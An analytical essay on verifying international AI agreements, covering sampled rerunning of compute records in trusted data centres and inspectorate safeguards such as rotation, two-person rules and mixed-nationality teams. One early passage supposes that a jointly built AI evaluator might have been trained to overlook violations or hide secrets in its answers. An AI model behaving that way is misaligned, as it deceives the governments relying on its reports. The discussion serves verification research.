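Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose rerunning some of a company's declared work in a mutually trusted data centre, which both sides believe is secure enough not to leak. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an unfinished design for a related system, adds a way to choose the work without revealing it. Combined, the procedure would go roughly like this:

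1. Devices attached to the company's network record what its chips are doing. The company keeps the records and gives the other side a "hash" of each one, a short string of characters calculated from the record.
2. The hash doesn't reveal the record, but if the company later altered the record, the two would no longer match.
3. The other side picks some of the hashes at random, and the company brings the matching records into the secure facility.
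4. Computers there check the records against the hashes, rerun the work and test whether it followed the rules. Only an agreed answer leaves the building.

Checking a random sample of records limits how much material is exposed. If the other side checks 1% of the records and a company has hidden 300 forbidden jobs among them, the chance of catching at least one is about 95%, but it falls to about 10% if there are only ten. The method is therefore likely to catch large or repeated violations but will probably miss a rare one, although it might still deter a state if getting caught once would have severe consequences.

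The difficult part is building a facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Harack and colleagues suggest placing it in a neutral country, controlled by a neutral institution, with nothing going in or out unless both sides agree. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if it feared an attack. Several such centres in different countries would prevent one host from threatening to shut the system down.

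Each side would also worry that the other had tampered with the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* tries to address this by having separately sourced devices repeat the same calculations, so that a device that had been tampered with would produce a mismatch. Mismatches can also have innocent causes, such as a hardware fault, so the two sides would need an agreed way to investigate them. Otherwise, a side that cheated could claim the mismatch was a malfunction.

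Rerunning a job can confirm what a company did, but checking compliance with some rules requires judgement. For these, Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of a mutually trusted AI system that would evaluate the other side's models. Both states would presumably have to build it together, or at least examine it thoroughly. It could read the same code and data as a human assessor and report whether the company had complied. Its memory could then be wiped, so that, unlike a human assessor, it would take nothing else it had learned home.

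Relying on an AI system would also require both states to trust it. Either might suspect the other of having trained it to overlook certain violations or to hide secrets in its answers. Restricting it to a short fixed answer would limit the risk of hidden secrets, but the system could still overlook violations. Scher and Thiergart say that such methods depend on favourable developments in AI. Most of the methods they survey would need years of research before use.

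Shih and colleagues treat oversight, technical proofs and verification built into infrastructure as complementary, and note that some are more mature than others. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections and other forms of greater access can often substitute for missing technology. An agreement made soon would therefore rely most on human inspectors just when the tools that limit what they can learn are least ready.

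### What still needs people

Technical systems can check only the computers they are attached to, so someone has to confirm that a company declared all its chips and that the monitoring devices are connected to the right cables. Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chip makers' production and sales records with declared sites, then looking at satellite images and electricity use. If the figures did not match, inspectors might have to visit an undeclared building.

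Verification would also involve interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict. Interviews are risky because a careless answer can reveal a method and the interviewer learns which researchers know what. A cheating state could also keep its best-informed employees away from inspectors.

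*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims to eliminate manual inspection where possible, to protect secrets and to work at scale, but still includes a lot of physical work. Inspectors would examine seals, sensors and randomly chosen components, while guards or cameras would watch who entered the data centre and which machines they touched. Inspectors and guards would not need to read code, so they would learn few algorithmic secrets. But one who replaced a sensor or ignored an extra cable for an intelligence service could expose far more than a person could remember, including model weights. The design would therefore let the inspected side insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other.

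## Rotation, two-person rules and mixed-nationality teams

However carefully governments and organizations vet inspectors, some disloyal ones will get through. An inspectorate can limit the harm they do, even without knowing who they are, by regularly replacing or moving inspectors, forbidding anyone to handle sensitive material alone, and mixing nationalities within each team.

How much a rule helps depends on what the inspector wants to do. An inspector needs a device and some unobserved time to copy a file, but can remember a training method without either. An inspector can also slant the findings to shield a friendly state or accuse a hostile one, without taking any secrets home.

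### Moving and replacing inspectors

Rotation can mean moving inspectors between sites or replacing them after a fixed term (a tenure limit). Both mainly protect the findings. Someone who inspects the same company for fifteen years may grow fond of its staff, accept their explanations too easily or start hoping for a job there, which is known as capture. Rotation also gives an intelligence service less time to study an inspector, find a weakness and make an offer.

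The UN moves some of its staff between duty stations. An administrative instruction (United Nations, 2023) allows staff in rotational positions to stay for up to five years at the easiest locations and two at the hardest. The rules seem intended to share out hardship rather than to prevent capture. They also exempt positions that require advanced technical expertise, which would probably include most inspectors.

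A drawback of tenure limits is that everyone who leaves still remembers what they learned. The number of people who pass through an inspectorate is roughly the number of posts, times the number of years, divided by the length of a term. The table applies this formula to 100 posts over 21 years, with an invented disloyalty rate of 5%.

| Length of term | People who serve | Disloyal people, at 5% |
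|---|---|---|
| 21 years | 100 | 5 |
| 7 years | 300 | 15 |
| 3 years | 700 | 35 |

An inspector who serves three years sees less than one who serves seven, but shorter terms mean that more people serve as inspectors. An inspector may need only an afternoon to learn an algorithmic secret, so for such secrets the number of inspectors matters more than how long each one stays. Short terms therefore make it more likely that someone will leak these secrets from memory.

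The risk of slanted findings depends on how long disloyal inspectors stay in their posts. A tenure limit doesn't help against inspectors who arrive disloyal, because their replacements are just as likely to be disloyal, but it does help against those recruited on the job. Suppose outsiders recruit one of the 100 inspectors each year, at a random point in that person's term. On average, the recruit has three and a half years left under a seven-year limit and one and a half under a three-year limit.

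Moving inspectors between companies also spreads secrets. If 100 inspectors cover five companies in fixed groups, 20 people at a time know each company's secrets. If everyone rotates through all five companies, all 100 learn the secrets of each, and a single disloyal inspector can take home the best idea from every one.

### The OPCW's seven-year limit

The OPCW's member states adopted a tenure limit in July 1999. The staff regulations, as amended by the OPCW (2018), define the body as a "non-career organisation" that gives no permanent contracts. A first contract normally lasts up to three years, and total service may not exceed seven. The Director-General can exempt language staff and locally recruited support staff.

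The regulations don't give a reason for the limit, but debates about it and about similar limits elsewhere suggest some. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which observes elections and monitors conflicts, limits most professional staff to seven years and heads of mission to four, according to an OSCE job notice. In *Is This Any Way to Run an Organization?*, written around 2009, Shkolnikov (2026) attributes these limits to governments that distrusted career bodies like the UN or expected the OSCE to become unnecessary.

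Turnover also frees posts for people from other countries. In 2023, some OPCW delegations objected that rehiring former staff might further disadvantage under-represented regions, according to the *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). The CTBTO, which is preparing to verify the nuclear test ban, has the same seven-year maximum and links it to staff rotation and the transfer of knowledge. None of these reasons concerns spying, so the limits are weak evidence that rotation protects secrets.

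From the start, the OPCW had trouble applying its seven-year limit, and in March 2003 its members still had not agreed when the period began. In *32nd Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the American ambassador, Javits (2003), warned that counting from July 1997 would seriously disrupt the organization, sharply raise members' contributions and provoke employment complaints. He wanted to count from July 1999.

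The next month, the members decided that an average of one-seventh of the staff subject to the limit should leave each year, but that until 2009 the Director-General could keep some people longer (OPCW, 2003). The OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) extended this exception to 2012 "as a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". The OPCW (2011) then amended it again, using the same words.

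The OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) reports that 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their regular terms in 2023. That was about a third of the OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors, whereas about 14 would leave each year if departures were spread evenly. The timing was bad because junior inspectors had had fewer chances to gain experience during the Covid-19 pandemic.

The OPCW has allowed the rehiring of former inspectors since 2014. Under its current rules, this is a last resort for when no other qualified candidate is available. Rehired inspectors may serve up to three more years and may fill no more than a fifth of inspector posts. Member states were due to review the arrangement in 2026. In its job notice *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* (2024), the OPCW sought people with at least six years' experience as inspectors to lead inspections and coach colleagues.

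The OPCW has kept its seven-year limit for more than a quarter of a century, but there are now two more exceptions. The OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the limit might make it less effective, and allowed up to three one-year extensions for no more than ten posts at a time. The OPCW (2025) then let former staff return once for another seven years, making fourteen in total, in up to 20 posts and normally after a break of at least three years.

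Rehiring former inspectors recovers expertise but creates a new loyalty problem, because they may have spent the break working for a defence ministry and come back with closer ties to it. An inspectorate should vet them again before rehiring them, and ask in particular what they did while they were away.

It is hard to tell how much damage the limit has done. Van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi (2017), in *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead*, found that constant turnover made it difficult to keep up with changes in chemistry, but that few people were complaining. The later exceptions suggest the problem became more serious. Other organizations have similar worries. For example, IRENA, the intergovernmental agency for renewable energy, has described itself as "very vulnerable" to losing knowledge and competent staff because of its own limits.

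The need to find another job can also weaken an inspector's loyalty. Shkolnikov worked with the OSCE for thirteen years under an exemption from its rules. In his experience, everyone without a government job to return to eventually put finding a new job ahead of doing the current one. Inspectors in that position would be seeking work from the companies and ministries that most want their knowledge. Seconded officials can avoid this search only because they still depend on their home state.

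Shkolnikov also describes managers who did nothing about problem employees because their contracts would soon end. An inspectorate with this habit might let an inspector under suspicion finish the last eighteen months of a contract instead of investigating. Governments that didn't want to reform could wait for OSCE staff to leave, and their own officials remembered more than the newcomers did. An AI company that had already dealt with five teams of inspectors would have a similar advantage over the sixth. Shkolnikov relies mostly on personal experience, and the OSCE staff he describes were not weapons inspectors, but none of these problems seems unique to the OSCE.

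### Pay and later employment

A tenure limit would be riskier for an AI inspectorate than for the OPCW, because AI companies would want to hire its former inspectors and could pay them far more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that senior engineers in frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Job notices support the lower range. The OPCW offered rehired inspectors an estimated $9,962 a month, or almost $120,000 a year. Even its director of verification would earn about $191,000, according to the OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* (2026). Andersson Sundén and colleagues give no source for the AI salaries, but even the bottom of their range is about four times an inspector's pay. Taxes may narrow the gap a little, since the OPCW can refund national income tax on its salaries if the government concerned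 reimburses the OPCW.

The pay gap affects loyalty as well as recruitment. An inspector who hopes to join a company at several times the salary may write a softer report without anyone offering a bribe. A rival company could later hire the same inspector for what they remember. If home states topped up salaries to attract better candidates, inspectors would depend on their governments again. OPCW regulations bar staff from taking payment from a government unless the Director-General approves it in an exceptional case. It would be safer for the inspectorate itself to pay a few specialists much more. Twenty people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year.

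An inspectorate could also ban inspectors from certain jobs for some years after they leave, as Harack and colleagues suggest for people who read code. Besides barring disclosure, the OPCW's rules forbid former staff to use unpublished information "to private advantage". The rule on use would cover an engineer who applies a remembered idea in a new job, which a rule against disclosure might miss. But it would be very hard to prove where the idea came from. A ban on taking the job is easier to enforce, because an inspectorate can usually find out where someone works.

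Bans suit AI better than many other fields because its secrets go out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe AI capabilities as changing in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so many methods might lose their value before a two-year ban ends.

Compensating former inspectors during a two-year ban would be expensive, though. With 100 inspectors on seven-year terms, about 14 leave each year, so the ban would cover about 29 people at any time. Paying each of them $500,000 a year would cost about $14 million annually, more than the roughly $12 million that all 100 serving inspectors would earn at OPCW rates. With three-year terms, compensation would cost about $33 million. The cost could be lower, because some former inspectors could teach or work in unrelated fields.

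A ban on later employment doesn't stop former inspectors from talking, and it is weakest against their home state, which can question them informally without hiring them. A two-year ban on AI work for companies and governments is probably justified for inspectors who read code. For those who count chips, it would be a heavy burden and protect very little.

### The two-person rule

A two-person rule forbids anyone to handle sensitive material or enter a sensitive area alone. In the best-known example, the American armed forces don't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their keys together to launch, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

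Computer systems can enforce a similar rule. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, which reproduces part of a US government catalogue of security controls, describes "dual authorization", under which a system carries out certain commands only after two authorized people approve them.

AI companies can use two-person rules to protect model weights. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists two-party authorization among the protections for weights under its ASL-3 security standard. The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days to copy. But the ASL-3 measures are meant to stop attackers other than states, and an inspector might have help from an intelligence service.

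Suppose an inspectorate applies a two-person rule and each inspector independently has a 5% chance of being disloyal. Both members of a pair would be disloyal in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, and at least one would be disloyal in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

If a loyal partner always notices and reports copying, the rule reduces the chance of a successful theft by copying from 5%, for an inspector working alone, to 0.25%. But the chance that a disloyal person sees the secret and remembers it rises from 5% to 9.75%, because two people see it. A two-person rule therefore deters copying, but it does not stop inspectors from memorizing secrets and can increase that risk.

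Even the protection against copying depends on the partner's skill. Someone who only stands nearby can't tell whether a typed command displays a file or copies it. The partner has to read and understand each command, which slows the work and requires a second expert. The rule also halves the number of tasks an inspectorate can do at once. Waiting for a second person's approval can also be dangerous in an emergency, according to the US government catalogue.

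A two-person rule can protect findings if both inspectors must sign them. One inspector then can't write a false conclusion alone, but can still steer the inspection, for example by spending the whole afternoon in rooms where there is nothing to find.

### When both inspectors serve the same government

The figure of 0.25% is correct only if the two inspectors' chances of being disloyal are independent, which is unlikely when they share a nationality. A government that has recruited one of its citizens in an inspectorate has probably tried to recruit others, and it can tell its recruits about each other.

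An inspectorate might have 100 inspectors, ten from each of ten countries. If one government has recruited five of its ten citizens and no other government has recruited anyone, 5% of inspectors are disloyal, as before, but the danger now depends on how the inspectorate pairs its staff.

| Pair | Both disloyal | At least one disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two people from the same country | 2.2% | 7.8% |
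| Two people from different countries | 0% | 10% |

One in ten same-country pairs comes from the recruiting country, and both members are disloyal in 22% of those pairs (5/10 × 4/9). Both members are therefore disloyal in 2.2% of all same-country pairs, almost nine times the rate expected if each member's loyalty were independent of the other's. Pairing people from different countries removes the danger of collusion in this example, but one pair in ten still includes a disloyal inspector who sees the secret.

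Pairing inspectors of different nationalities doesn't guarantee that they are independent of each other. The two may have worked in the same laboratory, or their governments may be allies that share intelligence. A company could also bribe both of them.

The US catalogue suggests rotating the people who share an authorization duty, so that they have less opportunity to collude. This helps when two honest people might gradually become accomplices. But a government that already has several agents can wait for two of them to be paired. With five agents among 100 inspectors and new random pairs every day, that would happen about once every ten days. An inspectorate should change partners often but never pair people from the same country.

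### How existing organizations mix nationalities

A mixed-nationality team extends this idea from pairs to the whole inspection. Its main purpose is to protect the findings from any one state's bias, and other governments are more likely to accept conclusions supported by inspectors from several countries. Members can also watch each other for unauthorized copying.

But each additional nationality gives another government a possible route to the secrets. UNSCOM had a wide mix of nationalities, and American intelligence still operated through it.

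The OPCW recruits from as many countries as it can and employs only citizens of its member states. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for chemical firms, a routine inspection team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if they will take and analyse samples. The OPCW sets the team's size based on the needs of the inspection, and Britain has accepted every inspector in advance. These practices do not guarantee that a particular team will include a useful mix of nationalities.

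British officials do much of the monitoring of inspectors. Two government officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down usually stay with the inspection team for the whole visit. When the team lands, the adviser and one of its members check its equipment against an approved list. At the factory, the inspectors lock and seal their workroom whenever they leave it.

These precautions work well against copying. They do less to protect the findings, because British escorts have no reason to object if an inspector is too lenient towards a British factory. An OPCW team may also split into two groups on a large site, which leaves each member of a two-person team with escorts but no colleague.

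The IAEA also employs people from many countries, but it can send only inspectors whom the inspected state has accepted, which lets that state influence the mix of nationalities. According to Roger Richter, only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors visited Iraq between 1976 and 1981. Both governments belonged to the Soviet bloc, so a rule requiring only a mix of nationalities would not have prevented this.

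Leaders can also undermine mixed-nationality staffing. Shkolnikov recalls that the head of one OSCE body surrounded himself with advisers from his own country, chosen without a competitive process, and sidelined his international staff. Other governments' delegates complained only privately because they expected the problem to pass.

Mixing nationalities also has practical drawbacks. An inspectorate may have only three people who understand a certain kind of chip, and two of them may share a nationality. Under a strict rule, it would then have to delay the inspection or send someone less competent. Recruiting people partly for their nationality also conflicts with the principle of hiring the best candidate.

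### Rivals or neutrals

To inspect an American AI company, the inspectorate could pair an American inspector with a Chinese one, or send citizens of two countries without frontier AI companies, such as Kenya and Uruguay.

An American and a Chinese inspector working together would probably have opposite biases, so neither government could easily dismiss a finding they both signed. Each would also be eager to catch the other copying something. But they might disagree about everything and produce two contradictory reports, leaving the governments no closer to an agreed finding. The Chinese inspector could also report whatever they remembered to the Chinese government, which is best placed to use it against the company.

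A Kenyan and a Uruguayan inspector would have less reason to favour either side, and their governments could do less with a training method learned during an inspection. The inspectors could still sell or trade the method, and a large power could pressure them or their governments. Beijing might also doubt that they had searched as hard as a Chinese inspector would. Independent experts would be difficult to find, because many of the Kenyans and Uruguayans who understand frontier AI have probably worked for companies abroad, perhaps including the one under inspection.

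Rival inspectors seem best for work that could cause a dispute but reveals few secrets, such as counting chips. Neutral inspectors are better for reading code, because the inspected state has the most to lose from what a code reader remembers. If China insisted on having its own inspector in the code room, the United States would have to decide whether a more credible inspection was worth the likely loss of secrets.

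### A team for one AI company

In this untested illustration, an international inspectorate sends four inspectors to check an American company's chips and examine selected code and training records. A large OPCW team on a routine inspection without sampling is the same size.

An American and a Chinese inspector check the hardware. They move to another company every two years, because the danger that they grow too close to a company is greater than the danger that they carry away its secrets. A Kenyan and a Uruguayan inspector read the code on the company's computers in a controlled room. They also examine the site's security so that the Chinese inspector doesn't have to. They belong to a group of four code readers, all from different countries, who work in rotating pairs. Each of the four stays with this company for a seven-year term, so that few people learn its methods.

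None of the four can open the model's weights. RAND, an American research organization, recommends encrypting weights and granting access by role. Inspectors don't need a role that includes access to the weights. If they have to test the model, they can send it questions through a controlled interface. RUSI (2026), a paper from a British defence think tank, describes such an interface as the only access outsiders have to closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

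Inspectors work in pairs, and the two members must be of different nationalities. Guards search everyone on the way in and out, and inspectors may bring only approved equipment. Both members of a pair sign each finding or record why they disagree. Inspectors who read code may not do AI work for a company or government for two years after leaving, and the inspectorate compensates them.

| Rule | Copying | Remembering | Slanting |
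|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from different countries | Deters it if the partner understands the work | No protection | Makes it harder |
| Searches, and no access to weights | Strong protection | No protection | No protection |
| Hardware inspectors move every two years | Little effect | More people learn about each site | Limits capture |
| Code readers stay with one company | Little effect | Keeps the group small | Allows more time for capture |
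| Two signatures | No protection | No protection | Strong protection unless both collude |
| Two-year employment ban | No protection | Delays use by a new employer | Makes a job offer less tempting |

An inspector could still copy something with the help of a company employee, or by tampering with a monitoring device in a way their partner doesn't understand. The code readers pose the greatest risk to findings, because after six years with the same company both members of a pair may trust its engineers too much. The inspectorate could have a new pair repeat a small sample of their work, but that would show the company's code to two more people.

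The largest remaining risk is that readers will remember the code. Over 21 years, four posts with seven-year terms would give 12 people detailed knowledge of the company's code. Two-year terms would raise that number to 42. At the invented disloyalty rate of 5%, the chance that at least one reader is disloyal is 46% for 12 people and 88% for 42. Long terms therefore reduce the risk a good deal, but it remains close to even.
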